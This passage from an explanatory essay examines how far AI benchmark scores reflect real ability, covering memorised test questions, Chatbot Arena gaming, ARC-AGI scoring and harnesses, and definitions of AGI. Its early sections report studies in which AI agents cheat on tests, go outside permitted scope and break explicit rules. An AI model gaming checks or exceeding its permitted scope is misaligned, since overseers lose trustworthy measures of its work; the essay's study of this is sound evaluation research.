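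Blocking access may also remove legitimate help, such as software manuals, and so exaggerate the effect. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from its files. Cursor competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, but its own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, so the study doesn't seem designed to favour Cursor.

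Even without gaming, a benchmark score may overstate how useful an agent is. METR (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified's automatic marking with the judgement of software maintainers, and found that many passing fixes would not have been accepted into the projects. METR does not see this as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities, since feedback or better prompting might have improved the fixes. But a score of 60% is still no reason to expect an agent to solve 60% of real problems.

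### How often agents cheat

Several groups now measure how often agents take forbidden shortcuts. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published rates for 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

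A low cheating rate in one set of scenarios does not guarantee a low rate in another. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave five frontier models a series of cybersecurity tests, and all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and cheating meant going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. Another AI model searched the records for such actions and may have missed some, so the institute treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

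How often an AI model cheats can depend more on the wording of its instructions than on which model it is. *ImpossibleBench* uses programming tasks whose automated checks contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On one of its tests, changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. A cheating rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and readers can't subtract it from the model's score elsewhere. Measuring how much cheating contributed to a particular result requires reading the records of that test or, as Cursor did, blocking the shortcut and rerunning the test.

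### Questions that models have memorised

The reassuring results from Kaggle and ImageNet are weak evidence about a language model that was trained on the test answers. Kaggle's organisers kept their answers secret, and an image classifier does not learn from web pages where people discuss the test.

Many benchmark answers are publicly available. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search for benchmark questions in DCLM-baseline, a large public collection of web text for training language models. The collection contained 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of college subjects, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a school science test unrelated to ARC-AGI.

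A model may not have memorised a question from a public collection, because its developer may have filtered the question out or the model may have retained little from seeing it once. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests memory directly in four base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. A second question counted as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options or context and the official answer, although none of this was in its input.

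Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from memory, including a spelling mistake in the original. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 85.4% of the science test OpenBookQA, but only 6.9% of MMLU. The other three models reproduced at most 0.5% of MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

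The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost 1.3, so leaks that this method can detect explain almost none of their scores.

The adjustment is far too harsh on ERNIE because it assumes that the model could not have solved any question it had memorised. It lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But ERNIE got about 86% of the questions it did not recite right, compared with about 92% of those it recited. The unrecited questions make up only 19.9% of the test. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE got about 97% of the unrecited questions right and about 99% of the recited ones. If the unrecited questions show what the model can do without memory,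 leaks added about five points to its GSM8K score, rather than the 74 that the adjustment removes.

That estimate may be too generous, because a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it. The matching rule also misses many memorised questions. By that rule, ERNIE recited only 6.1% of HumanEval+, even though HumanEval+ consists of HumanEval problems with additional tests. Only testing ERNIE on new questions of the same difficulty could show how much of its score comes from memory. Until then, its score on these tests is poor evidence of ability, though ERNIE may well have that ability.

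### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed answers to memorise, since its users ask their own questions. Developers can still enter several versions of a model and choose the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference, but four other models ranked between the two copies. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

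On the Arena's scale, a 38-point lead means winning only about 55% of the votes between the two models. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but they report about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, which is hard to reconcile. The live trials are safer evidence, and they suggest that picking the best of many versions can move a model up several places on a leaderboard where scores are close, but not that it can make a weak model look strong.

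Training on the Arena's data had a larger effect. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training material that came from Arena conversations. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult requests from Arena users, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained on no Arena material won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy trained on 30% won 42.7%, and the copy trained on 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% for the copy with no Arena material to 65.9% for the copy with 70%.

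Singh and colleagues regard this as overfitting to the Arena, but the model may simply have become better at answering the kinds of requests people make to chatbots, which a multiple-choice exam would not show. Some of the gain available to developers must come from familiarity, since 7.3% of the requests in one month's sample reappeared word for word the next month. To distinguish overfitting from real improvement, someone would have to test the copies on requests from people who don't use the Arena. The experiment does show that a developer with plenty of Arena data can double its model's success rate there without the model knowing any more history or chemistry. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with publicly released parameters shared less than a third.

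### New problems in theoretical physics

If gaming explained most of AI systems' apparent ability, they should fail when experts give them problems with unpublished answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert in the right speciality would typically need about a day or less to solve one. Some problems came from the specialists' private notes. More often, a specialist changed a calculation from a recent paper so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

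With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. It solved 46 without web search, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both with and without it. The problems were harder for other systems, even with web search. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Gemini's result also shows that a model can cheat very often in Gray Swan's scenarios and still have considerable real ability.

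One problem shows how the test separates recall from understanding. The task is to calculate how long a certain model of a black hole takes to reach a particular stage in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. Gemini and GLM found the paper and used its formulas unchanged, which gives the wrong answer. Astra had the same access to the web and answered correctly.

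The study has weaknesses, though none seems large enough to overturn the result. Each system had only one attempt at each problem, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked to developers. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the specialists found mistakes in their own solutions. Checking apparent failures more carefully than successes could inflate a model's score, but a system is unlikely to arrive at the same complicated number as an expert by accident.

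A more serious limit is that the problems are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. Astra's results without web search also suggest that it has memorised much of the published literature. This is not gaming, because knowing the literature is part of being a physicist. The test shows that the best systems can carry out calculations at an expert's level, but not whether they could choose a question worth asking. It also can't show how fast the ability rose, because no earlier systems took the same test.

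### Do correlated scores show a general ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI relies on this when it combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Some people go further and infer that the scores reflect one underlying general ability, much as psychologists have inferred a general factor of intelligence from similar correlations among people's scores on mental tests. On this view, gaming a single benchmark hardly matters, because it would barely change the estimate of general ability.

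The inference has a gap, because a developer can practise for all the benchmarks at once. Suppose that a model's score on each test is the sum of its general ability, its developer's overall effort at test preparation, and an error specific to that test. Let the three be independent, each with variance 1. Two tests then share the first two parts, and their correlation across models is

(1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 1) = 2/3

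Now suppose that nobody prepares for tests and general ability has variance 2. The correlation is again 2/3. Someone with only the benchmark scores could not tell these situations apart.

A new test that nobody had prepared for would distinguish the two cases. If preparation did not affect the old scores, the new test would correlate with the old ones at 2/3, as any other test does. If it did, the new test would share only general ability with the old ones, and the correlation would fall to 1/√6, or about 0.41.

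The evidence suggests that real scores reflect both ability and gaming. ERNIE had recited questions from tests of programming, science and mathematics, and its average over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four models. Someone looking only at the table of scores would have taken it for the most generally able. But practice for one test does not automatically raise scores on the rest, and MMLU scores did not improve in the Arena experiment. Gaming could produce a common factor only if developers prepared their models, deliberately or accidentally, for the whole range of tests. Large developers have the resources to do that, and any developer that trains a model on the public web has already done some of it.

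*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) comes closer to a test that nobody has prepared for. It measures how well base models predict many kinds of newly published text, which developers could not have collected in advance. It also cites earlier work in which models that predicted text better tended to score higher on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. That correlation would be surprising if the scores came mostly from training for the tests. However, an article published today may repeat one from last year, and *Uncheatable Eval* warns that a recent date does not guarantee that a test is free of text the model has already seen.

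So at least part of the common factor is probably real ability. But it may not be *general* ability in the sense that AGI requires, because correlations depend only on the differences between models and can't reveal a weakness they all share. Suppose that every office system on the market, Clerk included, needs thousands of examples to learn a new invoice code. The systems would still differ in how well they handle tax returns and contracts, and those scores could correlate almost perfectly.

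## Did the ARC-AGI tests, built to resist preparation, do so?

AI systems may all need huge numbers of examples before they can do anything new, and François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to expose this weakness. Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) follows a rule that should be new to the system. The tests have resisted memorised answers well, but they have been less resistant to practice on similar tasks. By December 2026 the best systems had scored above 90% on all three versions.

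### Why Chollet distrusts skill

As Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), developers can make a system as skilled at a known task as they like by giving it more priors, the knowledge they build in, or more experience, which mostly means training data. A chess program's strength may therefore reflect its makers' work rather than its own intelligence.

We can usually infer a person's intelligence from their skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability they could have applied to many other things. A machine may have reached the same level in a different way. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

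This is the reasoning behind his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill gained × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

*Skill gained* is how well the system handles new cases of a task after practising it. In the full version, the evaluator also gives each task a weight. Someone interested in human-like intelligence would give no weight to tasks that mean nothing to people.

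*Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test cases lie from what the system practised, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chollet defines it using two computer programs, the shortest one that handles the practice cases perfectly and the shortest one that does well enough on the test. The difficulty is the share of the second program that would be new code if it were built from the first. If the second program has 1,000 characters and 300 of them are new, the difficulty is 0.3. If the practice program already passes the test, the difficulty is 0 and the system gets no credit for its skill.

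*Priors* and *experience* are the built-in knowledge and training examples that the developer supplies. Clerk, the imaginary office system, needed 20,000 examples to learn an invoice code that a new employee learned from 3. If each began with built-in knowledge worth 100 examples, the totals are 20,100 for Clerk and 103 for the employee. If both also reached the same standard, dividing their skill by these totals makes the employee about 195 times as intelligent as Clerk on this task.

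Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. It is also unclear how to count the priors of a language model trained on much of the web. Chollet uses the formula as a guide to designing tests. A good test should rely only on priors that everyone has, give little chance to practise, and differ from anything the developer could have prepared for.

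A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that such learning is one manifestation of it. Chollet would not object much, since he says that other definitions may be equally valid and that his is meant to be useful. His formula also yields a quantity, so general intelligence becomes a matter of degree, as *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out. Anyone who wants to declare AGI on this basis has to choose a threshold. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, sets it at the human level, defining an AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

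### A grid puzzle and a game

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and has to work out the rule that changes one into the other and apply it to a new grid. In one simple puzzle, the "before" grids show green outlines on a black background, and in the "after" grids every black cell enclosed by an outline has turned yellow. The solver has to understand what "enclosed" means but needs no knowledge from school. ARC-AGI-2 uses rules with more steps, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

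ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple video games with no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's technical report on the test, describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells and controls made up of up to five keys, an undo button and a click. In a game called ls20, the player steers a small block through a maze. Crossing certain squares changes a symbol, and the player finishes the level by bringing the right version of the symbol to the right place. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

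The games use no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". The Foundation also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from its other games. It checked whether one program could solve two of its games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike.

There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The Foundation tests companies' models on 55 of the hidden games, which it calls semi-private, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

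### Scoring by the number of moves

An early preview of ARC-AGI-3 ran as a competition in summer 2025. Entrants were ranked by the number of levels they completed, and the number of moves only broke ties, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). A system could make up to 96,000 moves in a game. The two leading entries both searched as widely as they could in the hope of hitting a winning combination. For the full test, the Foundation made the number of moves central:

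score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and an AI system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. One that beats the human figure gets a little extra credit, because the ratio can rise to 1.15 before it is squared. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a system that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower the score.

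The Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks 50% would be too generous for a player who needs twice as many moves as a person. But squaring can give a lower score to the system many people would call the better player. A system that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of moves scores 25%, while one that plays three levels perfectly and then gets stuck scores 40%. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) interprets the squared penalty as a trade-off between speed and depth that every player of an unfamiliar game has to make.

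Squaring also makes low scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% in March 2026. If every game had five levels, the model could have got that score by finishing the first level of about four games as efficiently as a person, or by finishing the first level of all 55 games with between three and four times as many moves as a person, which would be a much broader ability. Squaring makes progress look more sudden too. A system that improves from five times the human number of moves to the human number rises from 4% to 100%, but without squaring it would rise from 20%. In official runs the Foundation stops a model at five times the median human number of moves, so the system in the 1% example would score zero.

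The choice of human baseline is also open to criticism. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the baseline is the middle performer among those who completed it, or the third best if four or five did, which in those cases means the third best of all ten players. The Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

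The Foundation chose this baseline because it considers a middle finisher "strong but representative", while the fastest player might be a fluke. People may also be better at the games than their failures suggest. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had about 20, and a win earned them only $5 on top of their fee. But a demanding baseline can only err by making a capable system look weak, so these objections weaken the low March scores as evidence against AGI more than they weaken the high scores that came later.

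*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) raises a different objection, that human-like efficiency should not define good reasoning. Two players can make the same number of moves with quite different ideas about the game, and a careful player may spend extra moves checking a guess. Move counts also leave out the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the Foundation paid its human players around $15 per game, plus the $5 for a win. Leaving out this cost is consistent with Chollet's definition, since his formula divides by experience rather than money, but it might matter to an employer.

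### From 20% to 100%

The first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Four years later the best score was only 33%, but it rose to 55.5% during the 2024 competition, according to ARC Prize (2024). The main advance was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters on a puzzle's own examples before answering. OpenAI's o3, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, followed at the end of that year. Models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in their training data. This is good evidence that ordinary training on text does not produce the skill these puzzles test.

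Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 37.6% for the best commercial model and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The competition's winner, which had to run on far less computing power, scored 24%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

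In the 2026 competition results, released on 4 December, four teams passed the Foundation's 85% threshold for the grand prize, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). A system built for these puzzles can pass ARC-AGI-2, so a high score on it is not a sufficient sign of general intelligence.

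The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% when the test launched in March. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, before scores began to rise steeply in July. The December figures below come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard harness, a model can keep notes from one move to the next but loses its other reasoning. The last column shows scores with the provider's own software settings, which preserve more of the model's reasoning.

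| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Squaring explains only part of this rise, because the models also began to finish games that no earlier model had finished. Before Opus 5, models had solved one of the 25 public games. Opus 5 solved five more, four of them at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

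### How much may the software help?

At launch, the Foundation decided that models would be tested for official scores without a special harness. Each model would get the same short prompt, telling it that it was playing a game and should try to win, and its written reply would carry over to the next turn. The Foundation argued that an AGI would not need people to build it special software for each new task.

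This turned out to handicap OpenAI's models, which could keep notes but lost their private reasoning after every move. In July, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own programming interface. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarises older material when space runs out instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%.

In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that comparisons between companies become less equal when each uses its own settings, but thought this tolerable if the settings and costs are published.

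The Foundation therefore published both scores for GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 62.7% run cost $26,098 and the 99.9% run cost $18,817, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work everything out again. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's settings even when its adjustable reasoning effort was set to "none".

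Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with OpenAI's settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, achieved under the standard harness. When both models are compared under the same conditions, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 38.3% to 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. Either way, it rose by more than 50 points in about two months.

The higher figure seems the better guide for a claim about AGI. The human players kept their memories between moves, so a model that loses its reasoning isn't getting the same chance. Astra's settings also meet Chollet's rule, since they are not specific to games. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, but it can mislead there too. In December, Gemini 4 Argon trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by more than 20 points under the standard harness, but by less than 3 points with each company's own settings.

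Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for the games while working with three public ones, and then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game TR87 rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game, BP35, stayed at 0%. These results show that a harness can greatly improve a model's play in one game without helping in another. They are weaker evidence that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones, which the Foundation says they clearly show, because neither game is among the three it names as the researchers' targets. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 had abilities in March that its official score of 0.5% did not reflect.

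Later entrants found that they needed less special software. Tufa Labs, which won the competition's first milestone prize in mid-2026, reported that its model played worse with hand-made tools than when left to improvise (ARC Prize, 2026). The third-placed entry scored best with all of its extra software turned off.

### Practice or ability?

The best-known sign of preparation comes from the older grid puzzles, whose files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. In late 2025 the Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers in a prompt that didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta.

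The model had clearly been trained on a lot of ARC material. But the public puzzles had been online since 2019, so it could have learned the code without anyone intending it to. The Foundation said it couldn't tell whether the preparation was deliberate or exactly how much it helped.

Practice on an enormous scale would help far more than the code. The Foundation describes how a developer could arrange it. A model invents new puzzles, solves them, and checks its solutions with a program, and the developer trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any hidden puzzle will resemble one that the model has practised. In Chollet's formula, generalisation difficulty then falls towards zero while experience rises sharply, so a score of 90% might reflect very little intelligence. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 were vulnerable to this because their hidden puzzles were so similar to the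 public ones.

The ARC-AGI-3 games are harder to practise for, since the hidden games have different mechanics from the public ones. One competitor found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of other puzzle games to teach it habits that help in such games.

The best evidence that something like this happened comes from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and Opus 5 scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on that test. On Witness it improved far less and roughly tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

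Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type. A carry-over test would show this pattern if much of the gain were specific to ARC-AGI-3. But the evidence comes from one person's benchmark, and the telling contrast comes from just two games. The squared score also exaggerates the gain on ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, noting that the model translated games into algebra, which researchers had not seen a model do before.

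The strongest sign of real ability is that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels in hidden games. According to the Foundation, it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. A system that searched at random could not perform this well within the limit on moves.

But a system that already knew the games could also finish them quickly. To test companies' models, the Foundation has to send the semi-private games through the companies' servers, and it acknowledges a small risk that the games leak. It could look for leaks in data it already collects. For each game, it estimates the fewest moves a player who knows the rules would need, and it records how many more a newcomer needs to explore. A model that had memorised the games should go straight for the goal, while one that was learning should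 spend some moves finding out what the controls do.

The 55 fully private games never pass through those servers. The best system in the competition, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in December. Its score shows that a system can learn many unfamiliar games without a leak, but it is not evidence of general intelligence, because the system was built for the contest.

Given the evidence, memorised solutions are unlikely to explain Astra's score, but practice on similar games could well explain part of it. Even so, a system that has practised on thousands of games and can then learn a new one faster than most people has acquired a real skill. How far that skill extends beyond games is unknown. A carry-over test of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in a quite different format could help settle that.

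Outside researchers can't easily check the headline result either. *Schema* (2026), which presents a harness that writes programs to model each game, reports results only for the 25 public games because the hidden ones aren't available for general academic use. Keeping games hidden protects the test from preparation, but it also means that only the Foundation can confirm a score.

The Foundation said in advance that to beat ARC-AGI-3, a system would have to match human efficiency on games it had never seen, averaged over all the private games. Astra did this on the 55 semi-private games with OpenAI's settings. The Foundation had also predicted, in December 2025, that the test would require new ideas. If most of Astra's score came from practice on similar games, that prediction was wrong, because such practice is an old idea.

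### Does a new test move the goalposts?

ARC Prize said in September that it was not claiming AGI, and it was soon working on a fourth version of the test. Critics see this as moving the goalposts. This is an old complaint about a pattern the writer Pamela McCorduck called the "AI effect", in which skeptics say a computer isn't really thinking whenever someone gets it to do something clever.

In 2019 Chollet agreed that the critics had a point. A chess program, he argued, is a product of its programmers' intelligence, and the intelligence it displays is largely theirs. On this view, beating a benchmark was never the goal. In December 2024 he said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

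That criterion has stayed the same while the tests changed. When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it also wrote that the gap between AI and people keeps changing and that measuring it would require new versions of the test. It would therefore be unfair to accuse the Foundation of inventing this rule after Astra's result.

The criterion requires that no such task exists, and nobody can prove that by failing to find one. Chollet doesn't say who has to search, or for how long. Even if a company's system passed every published test, the company would have no date on which it could say the system had met the criterion.

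Someone who looks only for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI may also keep finding them indefinitely. Some tasks are easy for us because of peculiarities of the human brain, and an alien with a mind as broad as ours might fail a few of them. We would probably still call the alien intelligent. Chollet can reply that the Foundation defines AGI by the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, so one lasting gap is enough to rule out AGI. That is consistent, but the definition is stricter than those that require only "most" cognitive tasks.

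A more practical version of the criterion would measure how hard it has become to devise such tasks. By that measure, the gap is closing. ARC-AGI-1 resisted AI systems for about five years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 16 months before a model passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months. This may be partly because companies try harder now, since all four of the largest American developers reported ARC-AGI scores in 2025. The Foundation has also had to work harder. For ARC-AGI-3, it set up its own game studio and tested 414 candidate games on people to arrive at 135.

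The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it is aimed at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a system to create new ideas rather than apply known ones. The organisers think current AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, and they cite recent AI proofs in mathematics.

Whether ARC-AGI-4 keeps to Chollet's criterion will depend on how much invention it demands. Ordinary people often improvise, for instance by using a shoe as a hammer, so a test of improvisation could still be easy for them and hard for AI. But few people ever have an idea that is new to the world. If ARC-AGI-4 required one, most of the people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 would fail it, and the charge of moving the goalposts would be much harder to answer.

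## Can a broad set of ability tests define AGI?

A system could score 100% on every ARC-AGI test and still be unable to follow a film, tell when a customer is joking, or remember last week's meeting. Some researchers therefore define AGI by a long list of abilities and test each one. They hope that testing so many abilities will stop developers from passing just by preparing for the tests. A developer can prepare a system for one test without making it general, but preparing it for every major human ability seems to amount to building AGI.

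The argument works for abilities, but not necessarily for tests of them. A look-up table with only 4,000 rows could answer every question in ten benchmarks of 400 questions each. Breadth makes gaming much harder only if each ability is tested with questions that nobody can list in advance.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance (how well they do tasks compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks they can do). A "Competent" AGI does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th. The next level requires the 99th percentile, and the highest requires outperforming all humans (*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025).

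The lowest level of AGI is "Emerging", roughly the standard of an unskilled person. The DeepMind researchers put ChatGPT there in 2023 because it performed below the Competent level on most tasks, although it wrote short essays at that level. Their 2025 revision still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved".

Morris and colleagues place several rival definitions of AGI on the scale, matching Legg's early definition to the Competent level and OpenAI's economic definition to the 99th percentile of skilled adults. "Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate people.

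The framework does not list the tasks or state how many count as "most". Suppose a list has 100 tasks and Clerk, the imaginary office system, reaches the Competent level on 60. Clerk is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means nine in ten. If someone adds 50 kinds of business letter to the list, all of which Clerk writes at the Competent level, its share rises from 60% to 73% although Clerk hasn't changed. Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, and they leave it to others to develop one.

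### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests.

Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test usually does well on others, so those tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, about ten broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones, such as induction, at the bottom.

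The definition gives each of its ten broad abilities 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
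| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. An evaluator might test memory storage by asking the system how a story it read the day before ended. To test retrieval, the evaluator might ask about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place, and see whether the system invents one. GPT-5 scored zero for avoiding such inventions.

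Hendrycks and colleagues' official website gives scores only for these two models, which newer ones have long since overtaken. In early 2026, Todd expected GPT-5.4 with a good harness to score higher, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100%.

### Does a notebook count as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strength in one area can hide a weakness in another, which makes the model look more capable than it is. They call workarounds that do this "capability contortions". For example, a developer can paste months of documents into a model's context to make up for its lack of lasting memory, or give it a search engine because it recalls facts unreliably. The researchers argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and stop working once a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

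But it's hard to say which workarounds to disallow. People keep diaries, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it. Language models also reason better when they write out intermediate steps, which arguably uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. The researchers tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets it do this.

In DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate a model from the software around it. They admit this has odd results, since a person doesn't become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And a history test taken with a search engine measures searching rather than memory. Their partial remedy is to give the human comparison group the same tools.

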